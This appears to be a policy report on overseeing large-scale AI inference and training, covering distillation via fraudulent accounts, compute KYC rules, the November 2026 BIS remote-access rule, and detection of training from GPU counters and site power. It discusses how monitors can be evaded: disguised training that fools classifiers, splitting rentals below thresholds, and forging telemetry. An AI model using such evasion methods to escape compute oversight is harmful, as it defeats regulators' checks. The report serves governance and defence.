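Commentators disagree about how much the campaigns achieved. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and probably came from a small team, while Moonshot and MiniMax made much broader use of Claude. The February numbers fit that view, since DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges and MiniMax for almost four-fifths. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before committing to new restrictions.

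Critics also accuse Anthropic of a double standard. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that AI developers commonly train on copyrighted books and articles on the assumption that the law permits it, then object when others train on their models' outputs. Shao made a similar complaint. The charge is relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, and perhaps to what the law should forbid, but it doesn't make the account data less credible. Using fake identities and stolen cards would be fraud whether or not distillation is acceptable.

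### Spam and influence campaigns

The methods for linking accounts should also work against a spam operation that runs many accounts, because shared payment cards, shared network addresses and synchronised timing show common control regardless of what the prompts are about.

Evidence from the prompts carries over much less well. Distillers ask for things that are valuable for training, often in a repetitive form, and a classifier can learn to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. A request for ten short posts in favour of a new law could come from a campaign office, an advertising agency or a foreign intelligence service. The text may be the same in each case, so the important facts are who publishes it and under what name. A classifier would probably make more errors on such requests. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag a million of every 100 million honest requests.

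An influence campaign may need only one account, which would leave the provider no group of accounts to find. The ten million short drafts in the earlier example would cost $25,000 with GPT-6 Astra, and one account in OpenAI's top tier could generate them in under 15 minutes without reaching its spending cap.

Providers find some of these operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes seven kinds of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations and scams. But it presents only a selection of notable cases, so it can't be used to estimate what share of such operations the company detects. In one hacking case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks. Links between accounts would have been little help in detecting them, because the key belonged to a real business with a genuine payment record.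 A sudden change in how the account was used would have been a better clue.

If a social network discovered fake profiles behind an influence campaign, it could send samples of their posts to model providers. The providers could then search their logs for the same text and identify the account that generated it. They would have to search before deleting the logs, and they would have no text to search for customers with zero data retention.

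## Customer checks and compute thresholds for rented hardware

A deployer who rents chips and runs an open-weight model leaves no prompts in a model provider's logs. Several proposals and one new U.S. rule therefore rely on compute providers to identify who is using large amounts of computing power.

### The compute provider as a checkpoint

Banks have to verify who their customers are and who owns or controls a company that opens an account. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks for computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Under their scheme, American compute providers would check customers who rent more than a certain amount, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than controlling chip sales because a cloud company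 can limit a customer's use or end their access at any time, while a seller loses control of a chip once it ships.

The scheme was meant to cover training of the most advanced models, not inference. This kept it simple, because few customers rent enough chips for such training and the threshold could be set high enough to exempt everyone else. A tenant with 55 B200 chips, enough to generate a trillion tokens in a month with DeepSeek-R1, would be far below that threshold.

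In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues assign compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect their machines and their customers' models from theft. This also helps limit the volume of generation, because a thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's limits. As record keepers, they note who rented which chips and for how long. As verifiers, they check what customers claim about their work. As enforcers, they refuse or suspend customers who break the rules.

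A provider can keep records with the data it already has for billing. The bill also gives an upper limit on the amount of computation:

FLOP ≤ chips × seconds × rated operations per second.

In 30 days, 55 B200s can perform at most 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at four-bit precision. A tenant that spends the month generating a trillion tokens with R1 uses 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventeenth of that, mainly because the chips' arithmetic hardware is often idle while data moves to and from memory. Training keeps that hardware busier. If a regulator assumed that the chips had run at 40% of their rated speed, which is plausible for training, it would overestimate this tenant's computation about sevenfold.

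Billing records also give some idea of the type of job. A large training run needs many closely linked chips for weeks, while a public chatbot needs more chips by day than by night. But a deployer generating a trillion tokens for its own use might book a fixed number of chips and run them around the clock, so its bill would look like one for a small training run. Readings from the chips might distinguish the two.

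### The 2024 proposal and the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and network addresses, and to find out who ultimately owned a customer. The identification requirement had no minimum rental size, so it would have covered even a foreign customer renting a single chip.

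The same proposal would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, but it did not require reports on inference. A foreign customer could have generated any number of tokens without triggering a report, though the provider would have known the customer's identity.

The proposal was based on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, dealt with identifying foreign cloud customers. The second, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, called for the reports on AI training. President Trump revoked the second order in January 2025. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but appears never to have issued a final rule.

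Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them abroad. Singapore-based Megaspeed International, for example, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press (2026). It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the government clear authority to control this kind of rental. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced it in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It was still not law when the law firm WilmerHale published *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* on November 18, 2026. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

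### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, did not wait for the Senate before issuing a rule on access to chips through foreign data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, November 19, while BIS was still inviting comments. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" because a presidential order requires that term.

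The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP (Total Processing Performance) is the measure of chip speed in US export rules, and aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips concerned. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026).

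The requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. BIS treats a change to a forbidden use as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips lawfully for local customers would therefore need a licence before giving a Chinese company access above the threshold. BIS decides on licences case by case, so it may still allow that access.

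Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's 400 B200s equally between two halls that it runs as one service.

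Chip sellers have to check the data centre's customers as well as the data centre. They must obtain information about its KYC checks, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller first resolves the doubt. According to the preamble, quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the ownership check is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

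These checks raise commercial confidentiality concerns. A data centre may have to tell its chip supplier who its customers are, and those customers may have to disclose whom they serve. The records need not contain prompts or outputs, so they are less intrusive than reading what a model writes. But a list of who rents how many chips can still reveal a company's plans to a competitor.

Data centres that already give restricted companies a "significant volume" of computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that applying by then isn't enough, and that the rule doesn't expressly define "significant volume". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that it is unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

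Separately, anyone sending advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The reports list the parties, their parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS would learn from them where the chips went, but not how many tokens the chips generated.

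BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. In its view, a 2023 control requires a licence when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. This older test has no minimum size. It would cover a Chinese company that rented 55 B200s from a data centre with 100 such chips, even though the rental would be far below 12 million TPP. If the data centre had 1,000 such chips, the same rental would meet neither test.

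It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal authority for all this. WilmerHale notes that the agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. The rule formally attaches to chips rather than to the rental service, which gives the agency an argument, but a court could still find that the rule exceeds its authority.

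### Whether the rule covers inference

The threshold in the November rule applies equally to training and inference because it depends on how much computing capacity a company can access, regardless of how the company uses it. The Bureau of Industry and Security emphasises training in its summary, saying the restrictions will make it harder for companies in the listed countries to train advanced models. But the background section describes the targeted level of computing power as usable for "training or running" them. It also lists uses such as cyber-espionage and weaponised disinformation, which a finished model can support without further training.

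The main exclusion exempts inference when a data centre provides computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that a system loses the exclusion if it is designed or used to generate new text, images, audio, video, software or other content, or if it incorporates a model that generates such content. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent any number of chips abroad to rank its products, but it may need a licence if the same system also writes the product descriptions.

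Anyone relying on the exclusion must report the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed. But a compute provider usually can't see what its tenant's software is doing, so it may have little more than the tenant's word that the system only ranks products.

The rule may also cover customers who buy output instead of renting chips. It applies to indirect access, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says includes cases where a data centre's customer trains models for a restricted company or merely provides models to one. Suppose a model provider in Singapore runs its service on 5,000 rented B200s, and a Chinese company buys 2% of the output. The chips total 180 million TPP, and the Chinese company's share is 3.6 million. The service exceeds the threshold if the whole system counts, but not if only that share does.

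An operator would need a method for dividing shared capacity among customers. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that this is difficult in practice because customers share machines, workloads move between sites, and intermediaries can hide who receives the computing power. Giving restricted customers their own machines would simplify this division. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping restricted customers' computing capacity separate from that of other customers. This would reduce efficiency somewhat, because each group's batches would be smaller.

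### Twelve million TPP in chips and tokens

The TPP of a chip is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Multiplications and additions count separately. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros, which gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

At sixteen bits, the chip is half as fast but each number is twice as long, so the result is the same. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a restricted company can have access to up to 757 H100s at one data centre without exceeding the threshold.

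National Law Review also gives ratings for newer chips. The table combines these ratings with the R1 speeds used earlier, which are for short prompts and fully loaded machines. The H200 has the same rating as the H100.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | R1 output in 30 days from that many chips | Share of the threshold used by a trillion-token month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
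| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 2.5 trillion tokens | 41% |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 6.1 trillion tokens | 17% |
| GB300 | 54,000 | 222 | 4.1 trillion tokens | 25% |

A Chinese company could therefore generate about six trillion tokens a month on 333 B200s at one data centre without triggering the new control. Renting the chips at Nebius's price of $8.50 per chip-hour would cost about $2 million a month.

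This threshold is low compared with earlier policy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now repealed, would have allowed 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence. In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The 222 GB300s in the table would draw about half a megawatt, by the power estimate used earlier.

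In February 2025, DeepSeek's service used an average of 1,814 H800 chips, which have the same arithmetic speed as the H100, for a total of 28.7 million TPP. If DeepSeek had rented them all from one foreign data centre under today's rule, the operator would have needed a licence. The service generated 168 billion output tokens a day, or about five trillion a month. Generating that many tokens with R1 today takes about 277 B200s, or 10 million TPP. The chips needed to process the prompts would probably bring the total above 12 million.

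Prompts also greatly affect the hardware needed to generate a trillion tokens in a month. With eight input tokens for every output token, the 281 GB300s that R1 needed come to 15.2 million TPP, which is above the threshold. DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash might need only 70 GB300s for the same traffic, or 3.8 million TPP, so the same volume of output could require a licence with one model but not the other.

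TPP also doesn't measure how long the chips run. A customer with access to 300 B200s for a year could produce about 66 trillion R1 tokens without exceeding the threshold, while access to 400 B200s for a single day exceeds it but would produce only about a quarter of a trillion. A capacity limit makes sense for preventing a company from assembling a powerful cluster, but it doesn't limit how much text a smaller cluster generates over time.

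### Several providers, and providers in other countries

A deployer can spread inference over many data centres more easily than training. The chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, so slow connections between sites waste much of the chips' capacity. Inference requests don't depend on each other, so a deployer who needs 281 GB300s could rent 141 from one company and 140 from another, and send half of the prompts to each. Each provider would supply about 7.6 million TPP.

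The November rule would treat the two providers together only if their data centres are linked. The definition covers digital connections that let facilities balance workloads, and a lawyer could argue that the customer's own software creates one. But the providers may not know about each other. The rule also doesn't settle whether an operator must add up the access of separate restricted customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If it must, six customers using 55 B200s each would together stay just below 12 million TPP, and a seventh would take the total above it.

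Banking law has a partial solution to splitting. American banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. A similar ban for computing power would need someone to add up each customer's use across providers, which no single provider can do. The government could keep a register of only each customer's verified identity, chip type and hours, without knowing what the customer was computing. The register would still hold sensitive business information about many law-abiding companies in one place. Recording only rentals above a minimum size would protect small customers' privacy but would also let a deployer avoid the register by splitting its work into smaller rentals.

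Registers would also have to cover more than one country. The November rule reaches foreign companies because their chips depend on American technology. A data centre that possesses the chips must comply even if it had no part in importing them. BIS can threaten future supplies, and it says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The agency therefore has more leverage over operators who want to buy more American chips than over those who already have enough. The rule doesn't control chips outside American jurisdiction.

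The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule, by its terms, doesn't apply to a Chinese company renting chips from an American facility. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that company. Without that requirement, the new control is stricter for a data centre in Malaysia than for one in Virginia.

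The rule also depends on where the customer's headquarters are. A French advertising agency could rent 10,000 B200s in Norway and generate 182 trillion R1 tokens a month without needing a licence under the new data-centre control. The export control therefore restricts large-scale generation only in some cases, and the government has set no general limit on how much a tenant may generate.

### What training thresholds leave out

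The best-known compute thresholds in AI law, such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, are based only on the computation used to train a model. A regulator can apply this test before anyone uses the model, and the developer can estimate the figure in advance from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The result does not depend on how much users later generate with the model.

Such a test leaves out the text a model generates after training, as R1 shows. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, three times as much as inference, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. A deployer could generate a trillion tokens a month with R1 for years without changing this figure, because it counts only training.

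The Act's recitals do count inference toward a model's training computation when it generates synthetic data meant to improve the model before release. Using R1 to write a trillion tokens of training text for a new model would add 0.74% of the threshold to the new model's total, while using it to write a trillion tokens of spam would add nothing.

This gap matters more as developers find better ways to use inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 27 times the usual computation per task to perform like one trained with 10^25, since 10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27. The EU test would put the two models in different classes, but a deployer who paid for the extra inference could get similar results from both on tasks where more inference still helps.

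A threshold on inference could fill this gap for large users, but it would have to apply to deployers, because the amount of inference depends on who uses the model and how. Inference would also have to be measured for as long as anyone runs the model, whereas the EU test can be done once per model.

### Choosing a unit for an inference threshold

A government could set a threshold for checking or limiting large-scale inference in several units. In this example, the threshold is just low enough to catch the trillion-token month with R1 on B200s, counting only output tokens. The last column assumes that better software and model design then cut the chip time per token to a third within a year. This is roughly the efficiency trend that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models, though applying it to every token is a simplification.

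| Unit | Threshold at the trillion-token month | What the unit measures | Monthly output allowed after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 7.4 × 10^22 | Arithmetic performed | 1 to 3 trillion tokens, depending on where the saving comes from |
| Chip-hours | 39,600 B200-hours | Rented time, busy or idle | 3 trillion tokens |
| TPP | 1.98 million | Arithmetic capacity available at one time | 3 trillion tokens |
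| Tokens | 1 trillion | Text generated | 1 trillion tokens |
| Money | $337,000 in rent | What the deployer spends | 3 trillion tokens at constant rents |

At this rate, a fixed limit on chip-hours would allow 9 trillion tokens after two years and 81 trillion after four. If the improvement were only twofold a year, it would allow 16 trillion after four years.

FLOP are a good measure for training because chips spend a large part of a training run doing arithmetic. In inference, reducing memory traffic makes each token cheaper without changing its FLOP, so a FLOP limit would allow no more output than before. Using fewer active parameters reduces the FLOP per token. V4.1-Flash needs 43% as many FLOP per token as R1, so a limit set for R1 would allow about 2.3 trillion tokens from V4.1-Flash. The compute provider also can't determine FLOP from a bill, as the seventeenfold gap for the 55 chips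 showed.

Compute providers record chip-hours exactly, but a new chip can generate many more tokens in an hour than an old one. A limit of 39,600 chip-hours would allow about 180 billion R1 tokens on H200s, compared with a trillion on B200s. A regulator would have to keep a table of conversion rates for different chips.

TPP provides such a table, at least for arithmetic. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed counts twice, so the threshold doesn't loosen when chip makers add arithmetic units. But generating text depends heavily on memory. The GB300's rating is 50% higher than the B200's, yet R1 generated answers at nearly the same speed on both under the ordinary online conditions used earlier, so the threshold allows fewer R1 tokens on the GB300. Software can also speed up a chip without changing its rating. The best published R1 speed on the GB300 rose 1.6-fold in a year.

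Tokens are the closest measure of volume, and cheaper computation doesn't loosen a token limit. But the limit becomes outdated as newer models solve the same problems with less text. A token limit also suits model providers better than compute providers, who can't count tokens without access to the tenant's software.

A spending threshold needs no technical expertise to apply, and every provider knows how much each customer pays. However, the amount of output a fixed budget buys changes unpredictably, because rents don't always fall. B200 rents rose 120% between January and the autumn of 2026. If efficiency had tripled over the same period, a fixed budget would have bought only about 1.4 times as much output. Spending also varies with discounts and long contracts, so two customers with identical workloads might fall on different sides of the threshold.

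For a compute provider, the most practical measure is probably TPP multiplied by rental time, with a correction for memory speed. Unlike the November rule, this would treat 300 B200s for a year as a larger job than 400 for a day. The threshold would still need regular updating. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 12 million TPP would have to fall to 4 million after one year and 1.3 million after two to cover the same level of output. The last figure equals only 37 B200s, which would rent for about $226,000 a month at Nebius's current price. Many ordinary businesses might rent that much, so each update would also subject more innocent customers to checks.

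Some harmful uses would fall below any threshold of this kind. The influence campaign described earlier needed only 500 million tokens, including drafts. At the R1 speed used above, one B200 could generate that many in about 20 hours for less than $170. Even a compute provider that kept good records would have no reason to notice the job. An identity check for rentals of any size, like the one proposed in 2024, wouldn't reveal the campaign either. But if a platform found the posts and investigators traced them to the rented machine, the provider could tell them who had paid for it.

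## Telling from chip readings and power use what a machine is running

A compute provider often can't tell from the bill whether a tenant's chips were training a model or generating text. But the two jobs differ in power draw, memory use and chip temperature, which the provider can read without looking at the tenant's code or data.

### Why training and inference leave different traces

In training, the model first processes a batch of text in a forward pass, much as it processes a prompt. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as inference. Training also uses much more memory than running the same model, because the chip has to store a proposed change for every parameter and keep intermediate results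 from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

A large training run also proceeds in regular rounds. All the chips calculate, exchange their results, and then start the next round together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models each round as lasting about a second, with high power use during the calculation and lower power use during the exchange.

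Inference has no such common rhythm, because requests arrive, grow and finish at different times. It can instead be recognized by the heavy memory traffic described earlier. *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (2026) measured this traffic on a server generating text and found it close to the memory's maximum speed.

These differences are hard to see in hourly averages, so telling the jobs apart takes a reading every second or so. Training runs keep thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). But the representative inference site in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) also averaged 92% of its peak load over a day, and a deployer generating text for its own use around the clock could have an even flatter profile.

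### Nine readings a second apart

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests how much a monitor can learn from nine counters that NVIDIA's chips already provide. They measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data going in and out over the link to the host computer. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the job.

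The experiment had 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Of the training runs, 421 used software meant to make training look like something else. The paper gives inconsistent counts of distinct workloads. Its table of categories, the source used here, lists 93 for training, 40 for inference and 16 for everything else.

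Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into 30-second windows and summarised each window in 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much it varied, and whether it repeated at regular intervals. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (here 400), to label each window as training or not. It labelled 98.2% of windows correctly, catching 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

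The patterns over time were essential, because a monitor that used only the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic would often mistake inference for training. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 inference set-ups did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. Reading a long prompt, for instance, takes a lot of arithmetic per byte because the model processes a lot of text in one forward pass.

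The classifier also worked on hardware it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, and it was more than 99% accurate whichever model they left out.

Disguised training was harder to catch. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. To simulate an evader using a new disguise, they held one family out of the training data, trained on the others, and tested on the one held out. Accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises made without knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% when the average also included disguises made by attackers who had studied its inner workings. Against those attackers alone, detection ranged from 43% to 87%, depending on the family. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. For all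 the disguises that spread training over several chips, detection was at least 99.6%, even when the classifier had never seen them.

The held-out test probably makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, since the same two researchers invented all 20 families and an outsider might invent one less like the others. The experiments also used at most eight chips at a time and only NVIDIA hardware. The biggest gap for the trillion-token month is that the experiments didn't include inference for many users at once. Nobody knows whether the 3.06% holds for the large batches that keep tokens cheap.

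Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will always reveal training, because training on a token takes three times as much energy as running the model on it. Their argument holds for a fixed number of tokens, but the monitor has no count of them. A chip that runs the model on three times as many prompt tokens as another chip trains on does the same amount of arithmetic, and could draw about the same power. The classifier's success must therefore depend on more than total energy.

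### False alarms in a fleet of 10,000 chips

The 3.06% false-positive rate applies to each 30-second window of a chip's readings. If a compute provider had 10,000 chips and none of them was training, the classifier would flag about 306 in every window, or about 880,000 over the 2,880 windows in a day. A tenant generating a trillion tokens a month on 55 B200s would have one or two of its chips flagged at any moment.

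If 100 of the 10,000 chips were training, the classifier would flag 99 of them and 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

The provider can improve on this by combining windows. If errors were random, a chip not used for training would be flagged in about four of the 120 windows in an hour, and the provider could safely ignore any chip flagged in fewer than half of them. But errors are unlikely to be random, because some jobs resemble training for as long as they run. In the worst case, the classifier would wrongly flag the same 306 chips all day, and the provider's staff would have to ask the tenants what they were doing.

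Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of linked chips, so a provider that cares only about such runs could ignore isolated flags and look for groups of them. It could also require more certainty before raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, and they expect a provider to set a high threshold to avoid bothering customers, while a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms.

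### Telling one inference job from another

Knowing that a chip isn't training is useful if a rule restricts large training runs but not inference, as some proposed international agreements would. It is less useful to someone worried about inference itself. The distinction can also be unclear in practice, since a developer generating training text for its next model would appear to be running ordinary inference.

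WAVE, a system presented in 2026, examines inference more closely by reading 24 counters for each small program that the chip runs. Rahman and Tajdari report that it distinguishes families of inference workload with 87 to 93% accuracy. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes the task as checking whether a model meets a claimed minimum or maximum size. In one test, the method should accept a claimed minimum 25% below the model's real size and reject one 25% above it. A cloud customer could use such a check to confirm that the provider isn't serving a smaller model than advertised.

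The drawback is that WAVE slows the work it checks. It relies on a debugging tool, and Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200 to 5,300%, so a job that normally takes a month would take between 13 months and four and a half years. Spot checks would be practical, since profiling a thousandth of the work would add only about 1 to 5% to the total running time. The checks would have to be unpredictable, or the tenant could run the claimed model only during them.

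None of these readings reveals the text or identifies the tenant's own customers. A translation service and a spam operation that run the same model on prompts of similar length will have nearly identical power draw and memory use.

### From a site's power to a ceiling on tokens

Anyone who can read a site's electricity meter can estimate the most text the site could have generated:

ceiling = average power ÷ power per chip × tokens per second per chip × seconds.

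Take a site that draws an average of one megawatt for 30 days and contains only GB300 chips. At about 2.1 kilowatts each, the estimate used earlier, there could be 476 of them. The best published speed for DeepSeek-R1 on this chip is 9,393 tokens a second, which gives

(1,000 ÷ 2.1) × 9,393 × 2,592,000 ≈ 11.6 trillion tokens.

The power per chip is uncertain. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a test in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, although its maker rated it at 10.2. An observer relying on the rating would estimate 98 servers per megawatt instead of 119. If the figure for the GB300 is wrong by up to 20% in either direction, the ceiling is between 9.7 and 14.5 trillion.

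The type of chip, the model and the prompts make a much larger difference. The table uses the speeds given earlier and assumes that an H200 server draws as much power as the H100 server in that test. For NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, it uses the 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack of 72 chips reported in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. The H200 and Vera Rubin rows leave out power for cooling the building, so they somewhat overstate the number of chips.

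| Chip | Model and conditions | Chips per megawatt | Output in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | R1, no limit on delay | 952 | 3.1 trillion |
| GB300 | R1, no minimum speed | 476 | 11.6 trillion |
| Vera Rubin | R1, ordinary online service | 313 to 379 | 13 to 16 trillion |
| GB300 | gpt-oss-120B | 476 | 20 trillion |
| GB300 | R1, long prompts, 240 tokens a second per user | 476 | 0.13 trillion |

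An observer who knows neither the chip nor the model would have to put the site's maximum possible output at 20 trillion tokens or more, and much higher if a very small model would serve the deployer's purpose. The same meter reading is consistent with 130 billion tokens, about 1/150 as many, or with none if the site trains models.

So the calculation is better for showing that a site didn't generate a given number of tokens than for showing that it did. At R1's best speed, generating a trillion tokens in a month takes 41 GB300s, which draw about 86 kilowatts. A site with such chips that averaged less than that can't have generated a trillion tokens with R1 that month. But a mid-sized office building can draw 86 kilowatts, so an electricity company wouldn't find the deployer by looking for unusually large customers.

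Readings from inside the chip give a tighter limit on how much arithmetic it has done. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates this amount from the chip's clock speed and one counter that records how much of the time its matrix-multiplication units are active. The method works across a whole fleet without changes to anyone's software. For the tenant with 55 B200s, the bill alone allowed for about 17 times as much arithmetic as the job took, and a counter of this kind could close most of that gap.

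If the counters showed 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, then at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the chips could have generated at most a trillion tokens with R1, or 7.4 trillion with the much smaller gpt-oss-120B. The true number would be lower if the chips had also read long prompts. A spot check of the model's size, like WAVE's, would help show which figure applies. The workload classifier could also help by excluding hours it attributes to training, which produces no output for anyone.

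### Finding training from the site's meter

A regulator may not have access to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues therefore asked whether a single meter on the power supply of a whole data centre could reveal a large training run. Their method looks for the one-second rhythm. In a real run this rhythm drifts because every round has to wait for the slowest chip, so a test for one exact frequency loses track of it. They instead used a sonar technique that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It compares many possible paths the frequency could take through successive stretches of the recording and picks the one that best fits a slowly changing rhythm.

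When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. An ordinary billing meter records only a total every 15 minutes, which would average out the rhythm.

Only one of the eight kinds of disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried defeated the method. The strongest form of that disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. But over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of training runs disguised this way, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, the disguise also took 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

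If a meter had a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute reading, it would raise about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Judging each day's readings together, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day, would reduce this to about one every three years, which an inspectorate could manage even with hundreds of sites.

All of this comes from simulated power readings, however. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier research but had to build the model of inference themselves, including how strongly its power fluctuates. They deliberately made it noisy so that the test would be hard, but real inference may differ in ways they didn't anticipate. The method detects a regular cycle in power use, so another machine with a similar cycle would also trigger it. The simulated sites devoted 90% of their computing power to one job. If a company ran many medium-sized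 jobs at the same time, its power readings would probably be harder to interpret.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviewed the field in April, found no published study that gave false positive rates for detecting training from power use. The simulations are a start, and the next step is to repeat them with a meter at a working data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp have already taken closer measurements on real hardware. In their experiment, cited by Kimpson and colleagues, a probe clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. But the probe took ten million readings a second, and few agreements would give an inspector that kind of access to every chip.

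### When the owner controls the readings

The owner of a data centre can alter the readings taken from its chips, though a cloud tenant usually can't as long as the provider controls the host computer's operating system. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even advanced chips such as the H100 have no sealed log. A regulator who suspects the owner therefore can't rely on even a 98% accurate classifier unless the regulator can trust the classifier's input.

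Rahman and Tajdari list three features that would have to be added to the chips. The monitor must read the counters from a source that the owner can't change. The chip must sign each reading with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents the owner from resending old readings. The chip must also check at start-up that the monitoring software is genuine, because otherwise the owner could replace it with a version that labels everything as inference.

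Monfared and colleagues explore how a regulator could check a chip without any trusted parts. The regulator would send the chip a fresh puzzle, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and time the answer. The answer will be late if the chip is busy with other work or doesn't exist. Other puzzles test whether the chip's memory is free, or whether it can sustain a long calculation that can't be split into parallel pieces. The results show roughly how much of the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for. Monfared and colleagues describe them as indicators, not proof, and the puzzles also take time and electricity from honest owners.

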